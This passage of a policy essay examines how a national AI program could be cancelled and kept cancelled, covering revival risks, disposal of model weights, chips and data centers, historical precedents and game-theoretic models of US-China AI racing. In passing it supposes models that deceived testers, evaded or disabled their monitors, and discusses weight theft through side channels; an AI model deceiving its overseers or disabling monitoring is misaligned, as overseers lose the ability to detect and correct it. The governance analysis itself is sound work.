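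Every option the Augustine committee considered for missions beyond Earth orbit included a large rocket, so technical need explains why NASA wanted one, but not why it had to be the Space Launch System. The committee also considered a commercial design that might have been cheaper to operate, though choosing it would have meant shrinking and reorganizing NASA. Congress set the 130-ton requirement before the country had agreed where the rocket would go.

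Rivalry between Congress and the president probably mattered too, though this wasn't an ordinary partisan fight, since Obama's party controlled both houses in 2010. Congress had endorsed the Moon plan twice and resented a president dropping it in a budget request. But if rivalry had been the main cause, Congress would probably have restored all of Constellation. Instead, it accepted private crew flights and kept the rocket and capsule, which suggests that jobs and the lack of a replacement mattered more.

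### Could a law have kept it cancelled?

Congress voted to end Total Information Awareness, but it never agreed to end NASA's rocket building. No drafting could have fixed that, but if Congress and the president had both wanted to end the work, several provisions could have made it harder to revive:

1. **A ban on the activity.** The law could have barred money for any government-owned rocket above a certain size, whatever its name.
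2. **New competition.** NASA could have been free to build another rocket only by inviting new bids, without extending the old contracts.
3. **A reserve for closing costs.** With $1 billion already set aside, Congress could not have used termination liability as a reason to keep the contractors.
4. **Help for workers and towns.** Obama proposed $100 million for Florida's Space Coast and other affected regions, less than 3% of one year's exploration budget. A larger offer might have won some votes.
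5. **An end to the old spending ban.** The cancellation law could have repealed the ban directly, so that a stopgap budget did not keep the program alive.

Congress could have overridden all five measures with another law like the 2010 act. But the first two would have stopped NASA or its contractors from rebuilding the program on their own, and would have forced members who wanted it back to explicitly repeal a ban. The reserve and the help for workers might have done more, because fewer members would have wanted the program back.

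A national AI program could return the same way. Suppose a president halted a training program without a vote in Congress after a dangerous finding. Members with data centers in their states could then authorize a "national defense model" and tell the Energy Department to use existing contracts, staff and computers to save on termination liability. The new program might have a different stated purpose but train much the same models.

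Legislators may be less willing to revive an AI program that a board has publicly certified as dangerous. Constellation was thought to cost too much, but nobody considered it a danger to the country. If the board's finding were classified, most legislators would know about the lost jobs but little about the danger. A president who wanted the cancellation to last would do well to publish as much of the finding as possible and offer the contractors other work, such as securing and testing existing models, before asking Congress to vote.

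## What has to be dismantled when an AI program is cancelled?

Officials who close an AI program are left with its models, data, computers, buildings, electricity contracts and secrets. NASA can reasonably look for new uses for hardware from its cancelled Artemis contracts. An AI program's remaining assets need more care, because a new sponsor could use many of them to restart the work.

| Asset | Destroy | Store under guard | Transfer to civilian use | Sell |
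|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Safest, but hard to prove | Preserves evidence; a thief or a new sponsor could run the model | Suitable only for models that passed their safety tests | The buyer can run and copy the model |
| Training data and code | Slows a restart, though public data is easy to collect again | Helps investigators | Suits ordinary scientific data | Gives the buyer a head start |
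| Chips | Prevents reuse at a huge cost | They lose value every year | Helps science, but the chips can still train models | Recovers money, but the chips are harder to follow |
| Data centers | Seldom worthwhile | Costs money for guards and upkeep | Suits other government computing | The new owner could train models there |
| Power contracts | Ending them may bring a penalty | The government pays for electricity it doesn't use | Homes and factories can use the power | Another AI developer may be the keenest buyer |
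| Classified results | Loses the warnings along with the secrets | Hides the reasons for closing | Safety findings can go to outside researchers | Unsuitable |

### Why weights are the hardest case

Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte. A file of that size would take a little over two hours to copy over a gigabit office connection. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so a leftover copy can be used without the data center.

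Ordinary training also makes many copies of the model. Those spread across the chips' working memory vanish when the power goes off, but those that engineers save during a run, called checkpoints, stay on disks and in backups. If a program has 1,000 stored copies and an independent 99.9% chance of finding and erasing each one, the chance of erasing them all is about 37% (0.999<sup>1000</sup>). With ten copies it would be 99%. The most useful precaution is therefore to limit and record copies from the first day of training.

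Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors halting advanced AI development, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Even a tamper-proof log of every copy of the weights might not be enough, because an attacker may be able to work out the weights from physical signals, such as a chip's power use, while the model runs. The developer could do this more easily than an outsider.

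Computer scientists can prove that a small device has wiped its memory. In the simplest method, an inspector sends the device enough random data to fill the memory, then asks for a calculation that requires all of that data. A device that had kept its old contents would have no room for the new data. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven such methods on three cheap microcontrollers and found them practical, though slow devices took several seconds.

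The largest of those devices had 440 kilobytes of memory, less than a two-millionth of the size of a one-terabyte model. Many of the methods also assume that the device can't get help from another machine, which would be hard to guarantee in a data center. Even a perfect proof would cover only the memory that the inspector tested, not a drive in somebody's desk.

If operators encrypt every stored copy of a model's weights, destroying the key makes all the copies useless, including any that auditors miss. But operators have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone who saved a decrypted copy can still use it without the key.

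None of this helps once the weights are public. Hosting sites can remove a model, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall every copy, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests developing models that run only on specific hardware, so that a leaked copy would be harder to use, but engineers would have to build in that protection before a leak.

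### Reasons to keep a copy

A model that deceived its testers may be the best available evidence of how deception develops, and researchers could use it to check whether new tests would have caught the deception. Investigators may need the model to establish what went wrong. A contractor or an injured person might sue, and American courts can penalize a party that destroys evidence it had a duty to preserve.

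Ideally, only the dangerous knowledge would be removed from a model. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) judged existing "unlearning" methods insufficient and estimated that adequate ones were one to five years away. It also warned that the problem might be intractable for advanced models.

The optimizer state is easier to discard. Engineers save it with the weights so they can resume training exactly where they stopped. It records recent adjustments to the model and influences the next ones. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) points out that two models with identical weights will develop differently if their optimizer states differ. An archive for researchers or a court could often leave the optimizer state out. That would make a restart less convenient but wouldn't prevent it, because developers can train a finished model further without the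 old optimizer state.

A reasonable compromise is to keep one encrypted copy of the model offline and divide the key among three institutions, any two of which can open it together. No institution can then run the model alone, and the evidence remains accessible if one part of the key is lost. The copy should also have an expiry date, because the risk of theft accumulates. If the chance of theft is 1% each year, it is almost 10% over ten years. The custodian could be required to destroy the copy after five years unless a court order or a new law requires otherwise, so that those who want to keep it would have to justify doing so.

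### Data, code and classified results

Training code is small and as easy to copy as the weights. With the code and enough chips, a new sponsor could build a similar model even if every copy of the old one had been deleted. Much of the data is public text that anyone could collect again, but records of how the program filtered and ordered it could save a successor months of experiments. Former staff will also remember which methods worked.

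Deleting data is no more certain than deleting weights. *Unlearning at Scale* describes a system that removes selected records from the store used to rebuild a model, but acknowledges that this does not prove the records have been erased from backups, caches, checkpoints or other copies. No one can prove from a model's final weights that it never processed a particular record.

Classified results need sorting before anyone decides what to destroy. A description of how a model evaded its monitors could help other developers prevent the same thing. Instructions for reproducing the model, or a biological weapon design that it produced in a test, could help someone recreate the danger. The government could publish the description and keep the instructions and designs secret, although the two kinds of information will sometimes be hard to separate. Destroying everything would leave a future legislature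 unable to check why the program had closed.

### What are used AI chips worth?

Chips are the most valuable asset a government could sell, but their price is unpredictable. Renting an Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022, cost over $8 an hour at its peak but only about $2.10 by December 2025, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025). By November 2026 the rent was back up to about $3.11, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). Around the end of that month, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply.

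Companies often spread the cost of AI chips over five or six years, but Princeton CITP argues that a chip may be competitive for leading work for only one or two years. Fortune (2025) reported an estimate by the investor Michael Burry that large technology companies would understate this cost by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The research firm Alpine Macro thought such fears were overstated.

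If a program's $24 billion of chips lost their value evenly over six years, the loss would be $4 billion a year, or $12 billion a year if it took only two. If the chips sat in storage while officials argued about their future, this loss would far exceed the cost of guarding them. Selling them all at once might also push the price down, since a buyer needs power, cooling and expertise, and the companies that have these already own many chips.

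The choice of buyer affects safety too. Barnett wants governments to limit direct sales to small buyers and keep chips in large data centers, where officials can find them. But someone could also use a large data center to train the next dangerous model. If a program owned 1.1 million chips and sold no more than 5,000 to each buyer, no buyer would receive enough for a large training run, but officials would have over 200 buyers to watch.

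A registry would make either choice safer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes giving each advanced chip a unique identifier and recording its movements from factory to destruction, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that a registry is especially useful against developers who link chips at several sites, because linking them this way is less efficient and needs more hardware. Older chips that nobody registered would still go untracked.

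Officials could check a registered chip's location by timing its replies to a server at a known place. The server sends a challenge that only that chip can answer. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the challenge, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometers away. The check doesn't show what the chip is doing. It works best if manufacturers build it in, so a national program would have to specify it when buying the chips. Before any sale, staff should remove and shred the storage drives, which may still hold model weights.

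### Data centers and their power

Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, gives an idea of the scale. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that it has 946 megawatts of power for computing, the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips and a capital cost of $35.8 billion. It was the second largest AI data center in November, after one that Anthropic and Amazon have in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. (These are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.)

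Demolishing a cancelled program's data center would waste billions of dollars and achieve little more than removing the chips would. But if the building and its power supply remain, a successor program could install new chips there without waiting for construction. The government could reduce that risk by giving the site to an agency with other computing needs, or by selling it on the condition that nobody trains models above a set size there. A later law or a careless owner could undo either arrangement.

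SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 2 data center and shares it with two other companies, Anthropic and Cursor. If a national program rented part of a site like this and was then cancelled, the other tenants would keep running, and auditors would need to know which machines and drives the program had used. SpaceXAI also installed gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi to get power quickly. To cut power to such a site, an official would need control of its generators as well as its grid connection.

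Power contracts are the easiest asset to put to civilian use. Electricity no longer needed for training models can supply homes or factories, if the local grid can carry it there. But, as with a data center's lease, another AI company might be the most likely to take over the contract.

### How the United States closed a half-built collider

In October 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, which would have been the world's largest particle accelerator, after the project had spent about $2 billion. Costs were rising, and lawmakers were worried about the project's management and the federal deficit. By the time of the cancellation, builders had dug about 15 miles of tunnels and shafts south of Dallas and finished a magnet laboratory, a refrigeration plant and an office and laboratory complex.

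Nobody had a firm estimate of the closing cost on the day the cancellation became law. Energy Department officials guessed $1.1 billion. By March 1994 their estimate was $568 million, excluding what they might owe Texas, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1994). It consisted of:

- $173 million to close subcontracts;
- $78 million in severance packages;
- $25 million to restore the site; and
- $292 million for everything else, including security, maintenance, disposal of property and a $41 million contingency.

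The department ended 1,276 of 1,278 subcontracts within about four months. It let the other two finish because that was cheaper. One needed $544,000 of further work but would have cost an estimated $632,000 to end.

Site restoration had been a $110 million item only a month earlier. The former contractor had planned to refill the tunnel, but technical advisers said letting it fill with water would be better and cheaper. Flooding also made construction harder to resume.

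After the Superconducting Super Collider was cancelled, Texas asked the federal government for a refund of $539 million. GAO's *Texas's Collider Claim* (1994) reports that the Energy Department agreed the state had invested about $500 million, but the two sides had not reached a settlement. If Texas had received everything it asked for, the total cost of termination would have been about $1.1 billion, as officials first guessed. A national AI program that accepts money, land or computing from states and companies should agree with them in advance on who gets what if it closes.

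People made about 80 suggestions for reusing the equipment, and a Texas panel favored a superconductivity center, a computing center and a cancer treatment facility. The department asked for another $180 million, partly to pay for uses it had not yet chosen. Congress refused, but let the department spend $65 million of the shutdown money to finish partly built facilities. GAO remarked that Congress appeared to be funding projects it had not yet authorized. The main site later went to Ellis County, which had trouble selling it. A chemical company bought it in 2012, almost 20 years after the cancellation.

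### Saving for the end of a nuclear plant

Owners of American nuclear plants have to prepare for closure while the plants are still operating. Under rules the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 1988, each owner must show that it will have the money to remove a reactor safely from service and clean up its radioactivity. The minimum amount depends on the type of reactor and rises each year with the cost of labor, energy and waste burial. Owners commonly save the money in trust funds.

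Owners report on their funds every two years, or every year when a plant is within five years of closing. They must correct any shortfall before the next report is due. NRC's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings* (2026) identified no shortfalls at the 94 operating reactors, whose funds held about $84 billion at the end of 2024. The funds for the 23 reactors in decommissioning held another $11.5 billion and also passed, in some cases because the owners provided extra financial guarantees.

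These results depend partly on the stock market. A study by the investment consultant Callan found that the funds covered almost 100% of estimated costs in 2024, up from 82.5% in 2022, largely because share prices had risen. The NRC's minimum is also meant to cover only the bulk of the cost. For the first reactor at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report* projects that the fund will hold $415 million before decommissioning starts, while the estimated cost is $921 million. The NRC doesn't necessarily count such a gap as a shortfall, because the fund can keep growing while the owner spends it.

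The rule has still ensured that most of the money exists before a plant closes, an assurance the collider's managers did not have. Oversight of how owners spend the money is weaker. A 2025 assessment published by the NRC Office of the Inspector General recommended more monitoring and written procedures.

Setting aside money to close a plant also doesn't ensure that it stays closed. Nuclear Regulatory Commission records show that the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan was already in decommissioning when it officially returned to operational status in August 2025. It could reopen because it was still standing and there was demand for its electricity.

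### A wind-down plan for an AI program

A national AI program could borrow the nuclear rule and add protection against a restart. The program would submit a wind-down plan to the board that certifies its termination triggers, and Congress would release no construction money until the board approved the plan.

The plan would depend on an asset register, covering both agencies and contractors, that lists every stored copy of the weights, every chip and drive, every site and power contract, and who has access to each. Auditors would compare the register with what they found in surprise inspections, because an unchecked register would omit the copies that matter most.

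The program would also pay into a reserve that its managers couldn't draw on. A nuclear plant can save for decades, but an AI program might close after three years. If closing would cost $3 billion and the program saved for it in 40 equal yearly payments, it would have only $225 million after three years. Congress should therefore require the program to set aside the full cost of closing each site before it opens. If closing costs were about 28% of the money spent, as they were for the collider, a site as expensive as Colossus 2 would need $10 billion. That is probably too much, since a data center is easier to reuse than a tunnel. The reserve should be in cash or government bonds, because the event that closes an AI program could also lower share prices.

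A named custodian would take over on the day of cancellation. With illustrative deadlines, the work might go as follows:

1. Within 72 hours, operators stop all training, and the custodian takes control of the encryption keys, the sites and the register.
2. Within 30 days, auditors account for every copy of the weights. Operators delete all but the sealed archive and any models that hospitals or agencies may keep using for a limited time.
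3. Within 90 days, contractors destroy their copies of the training code and checkpoints and swear that they have done so, with criminal penalties for lying.
4. Within a year, the custodian transfers or sells the chips to registered data centers and hands over the buildings and power contracts.
5. After five years, the custodian destroys the archive unless a court order or a new law requires otherwise.

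Supporters of the program will object especially to the third step, because it destroys work that cost billions and might be useful if the danger turned out to be a false alarm. Officials could partly answer this objection by sealing the code alongside the weights until the fifth year. But that would leave a nearly complete program in one place, and anyone who wanted to revive it would find the custodian the most attractive sponsor. The law should therefore give custody to an agency that doesn't develop AI, and bar it from running the archived model except for research the board has approved.

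## Does a cancellable program look weak to rivals?

Supporters of a crash program, such as the one the U.S.-China Commission wants, could object that a published way to stop it would help China. The objection has four parts:

- A rival that expects the program to expire can stall any negotiation until the date passes.
- Before each review, it can spread scare stories or quietly support campaigns against the program.
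- It can ignore threats that rest on the program, such as a warning that the US will keep training stronger models until China accepts limits.
- Allies may hesitate to host data centers or share secrets with a program that might close in two years, and suppliers may hold back too.

Waiting for an American program to expire makes sense for a rival only if expiry looks likely. Suppose China values an American halt at 30 and would lose 10 by accepting the limits Washington wants in return. The deal is then worth 20 to China, while waiting is worth 30 times the chance that the program expires anyway, so China should wait only if it puts that chance above two-thirds. Congress usually renews expiring security powers, so a well-informed rival would probably put the chance much lower. But if renewal is that predictable, the expiry date is also a weak safeguard.

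Surviving a review can make a program look stronger. Kenneth Schultz argues in *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001) that a government's threats are more believable when an opposition that is free to criticize them supports them. Suppose Chinese analysts think Congress is equally likely to be determined or half-hearted about a program, and that a determined Congress would renew it 95% of the time and a half-hearted one 40%. After a renewal, the analysts should raise their estimate that Congress is determined from 50% to about 70%, whereas a program that never faced a vote would give them no reason to change it.

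### Commitment and assurance

Much of the theory behind the objection comes from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in which the economist Thomas Schelling showed that a negotiator can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridges behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to assume that it will fight. Similarly, a government that signs unbreakable ten-year AI contracts might convince a rival that trying to outlast it is pointless. This works only if the rival can still back down, because if both governments have made such commitments, they both race.

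Schelling added in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat needs a matching assurance, because people give in only if they expect that doing so will spare them. If the United States can stop its AI program, it can offer to restrain the program in return for Chinese restraint. Otherwise it can't give China this assurance, because China would face the same American program whether or not it accepted limits.

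A cancellable program may also frighten rivals less. Chessen and Martell call it dangerous and misguided to think of AGI as a "wonder weapon" that would bring a decisive advantage just by existing. A rival that believes AGI is such a weapon, and that nothing can stop the US from building it, has reason to speed up or attack first.

### Two kinds of rival

A small game can test both arguments. Each country either stops or races, without knowing what the other will do. The table uses invented numbers for the value of each outcome to two possible rivals, one cautious and one ambitious.

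| Outcome | Cautious rival | Ambitious rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries stop | 4 | 3 |
| The rival races alone | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| The rival stops alone | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability the rival assigns to the US stopping. For the cautious rival, stopping is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so it stops if *p* is above one half. For the ambitious rival, stopping is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 1 + 3*p*. Racing is always better by one point, so the ambitious rival never stops.

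Making the American program cancellable can raise *p*, but this helps only with the cautious rival, and only if that rival can see that the program is cancellable. A secret stopping rule would not change the rival's estimate of *p*. Suppose a US law would stop the program with 80% probability, but Chinese analysts think there is a 50% chance that the law is just for show. Their estimate of *p* is 40%, so China races. Stopping would make sense for China only if its analysts were more than 62.5% sure that the law was real.

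An ambitious rival might still cooperate if the two countries faced the choice repeatedly and each would permanently resume racing once the other cheated. A country that cheats gets 4 in that round and 1 in every later round, while continued cooperation gives it 3 each round. Cooperation is the better choice if the chance of another round is always above one third. But a short lead in AI might settle the contest, leaving no later round in which to punish the cheating.

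The threat to resume also conflicts with the aim of keeping a cancelled program cancelled. A government could delete a dangerous model but keep the chips, so that it could start again after a new vote. That threat would be weaker and take longer to carry out than one backed by a finished model in storage.

### NATO's offer to cancel its missiles

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles there starting in 1983, but offered to reconsider if arms talks succeeded. Deployment would go ahead unless NATO changed its decision, so this is a precedent for conditional cancellation rather than for an expiry date.

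Much of what the objection predicts then happened. Moscow encouraged the European peace movement, though most of the hundreds of thousands of marchers had their own reasons. When the West German parliament approved deployment in November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out. They returned to arms talks in 1985, and in December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished all their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors watched.

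This result supports both sides of the argument. NATO's determination to deploy the missiles gave Moscow a reason to bargain, and NATO could offer a deal because it was willing to cancel them. The offer to negotiate also helped European governments accept the missiles, which suggests that allies may prefer a program that can be cancelled. But Gorbachev came to power between the walkout and the treaty. He wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, and early in 1987 he stopped insisting that the treaty be tied to limits on American missile defenses. Without a new Soviet leader, the missiles might have stayed for many more years.

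The Dutch government tried something closer to a termination trigger. In June 1984 it announced that it would accept its share, 48 cruise missiles, if the Soviet Union had more than 378 SS-20s on November 1, 1985. The Soviet Union had 17 months' notice, but NATO counted 441 on that date, and the Dutch agreed to deploy. Forty-eight missiles were probably too few to change Soviet plans.

### Safeguard as a bargaining chip

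President Nixon proposed Safeguard, a system to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, in March 1969. That August, a Senate amendment to block it failed on a 50–50 vote, and Vice President Spiro Agnew added a vote against the amendment. After arms talks with the Soviet Union opened in November, the administration defended Safeguard as a bargaining chip, arguing that cutting it would give away something the negotiators could trade.

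In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites, later reduced to one. The American missile defense program had come close to defeat in the Senate, and the Soviet Union could have waited for the program's opponents to win. It agreed to limits instead, which is evidence against the idea that rivals always wait for a contested program to be cancelled.

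The ABM Treaty isn't strong evidence that Safeguard worked as a bargaining chip. Both governments had reasons to doubt missile defense, since an attacker could usually add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. Moscow also wanted better relations and recognition as Washington's equal. The two governments might have signed a treaty without Safeguard, perhaps later or on different terms. The US finished one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, and the House voted to shut it down the day after it became fully operational in October 1975.

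Bargaining chips can also become hard to give up. Henry Kissinger supported a long-range cruise missile in 1973 partly as something to negotiate away, but the Pentagon grew attached to it and resisted limits. A president who started an AI program in order to bargain with China could also find it hard to give up, because by the time of the talks the program would have contractors and supporters in Congress.

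### Models of AI races

In the small game, countries either stop or race. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, instead lets competitors choose how careful to be. Each team gets a random level of ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes no disaster equals the winner's safety level.

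If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of

*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1.

Here *n* is the number of teams and *μ* is the highest possible ability, so a larger *μ* means talent matters more compared with cutting corners. The last term, *e*, is enmity, which runs from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, to 1, where it considers that victory as bad as a disaster. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and full enmity, *s* is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls by half, *s* reaches 1 and the risk disappears. Real risks would not disappear so neatly, but the model is a reason to care whether a program frightens a rival.

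Armstrong and his coauthors also found that teams take more risks when they know one another's abilities. A team that knows it is just behind, for instance, can see that being slightly less safe would put it ahead. This complicates the advice to let rivals see that a program can stop. The government would want to publish its stopping rules without revealing how close the program is to its goal, but a pause after a dangerous finding would reveal something about the program's progress as well as its rules.

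*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han and colleagues, 2022) simulates developers who can make pacts to work safely. Pacts with penalties for breaking them led to good outcomes in short races. Between governments, someone would first have to detect a violation, and no court could reliably punish it, so the main penalty a country could impose would be to resume its own program.

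### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state crash program would provoke the conflict it was meant to win. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They think a rival would try to stop the US from building a system that could dominate it or escape control. The rival would first spy on the program, then covertly sabotage it, then attack its data centers with cyberweapons and finally, perhaps, with missiles. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

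Critics of a centralized AGI project would rather see research spread among companies, universities and governments, according to *The problem with a 'Manhattan Project' for AGI* (Nusca, 2025). But their argument also applies to the design of a state program. A country that can pause its program can respond to a rival's warning before the rival attacks. If the program can't be stopped, a rival that fears it gains nothing by waiting and may attack early, while the data centers are still vulnerable.

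Supporters of an AI race could argue that a program that can visibly be paused invites blackmail, because a rival could threaten sabotage whenever it wanted a delay. This risk is serious if the program stops whenever a rival complains, but smaller if it stops only after its own certifier finds a danger or as part of a deal in which the rival stops too.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that deterrence by sabotage would stay stable, because it requires security strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt each other's work. They rate the risk of war as high both under this kind of deterrence and under a US national project. They prefer an international "off switch", meaning the equipment, laws and institutions needed to halt dangerous AI work everywhere.

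### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. In September they agreed to start a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts both measures seventh on its list.

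Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports his speech, adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

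None of these announcements limits the training of stronger models or explains how either country would check on the other. Public statements also don't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US further restricted China's access to advanced chips. In terms of the game, neither leader has given the other much reason to expect a halt.

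It is also unclear which kind of rival each country is. Trump told reporters in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins", which sounds like the ambitious kind. Xi has called for AI to stay under human control, but he could say that whether or not he meant it. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together.

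### An expiry date and a danger trigger send different signals

| When the program stops | What a rival may conclude | How it might take advantage |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date, unless Congress renews it | American support may run out, whatever the rival does | Wait, or campaign before the vote |
| After a board certifies a danger | The US fears the technology itself | Steal a model or stage an incident to cause a pause |
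| When the rival verifiably stops too | A deal is available | Keep working in secret |

The objection that a cancellable program looks weak is strongest against a fixed end date, because a rival can wait for that date without having to do anything itself. Congress may still want the date as a check on cost and drift, but it shouldn't expect China to show restraint in return.

A danger trigger can change whether a rival prefers to race. The ambitious rival values racing alone at 4 and joint restraint at 3. If it learns that any further race, by one country or both, has a 50% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth 0 to everyone, the value of racing alone falls to 2 and that of joint racing to 0.5, while joint restraint stays at 3. The rival then prefers to stop if it thinks the chance that the US will stop is above one third. If the chance of catastrophe were below 25%, the rival would go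 on racing whatever the US did.

The evidence of danger has to be alarming, and the rival has to believe it. China might suspect that an American warning was a trick to slow it down. A costly halt would be more convincing than a statement, but a data center that has stopped training and still runs older models can look much the same from outside as one that is still training. Foreign inspectors could tell the difference if the US admitted them.

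A rival may be easier to convince if it can check the danger for itself. If American testers found that a model had disabled its monitoring, the US could send China the test, but not the model, through the incident channel. Chinese developers could then run the test on their own systems. They might find nothing, or hide what they found. The test could also help them build a stronger model, so the board would have to decide which details to leave out.

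The trigger that pauses the program after a theft is the easiest to exploit, because a spy agency that stole American weights would get both a copy of the model and a pause in the American program. Congress could limit that gain by ending the pause as soon as hired attackers failed to get in by the same route.
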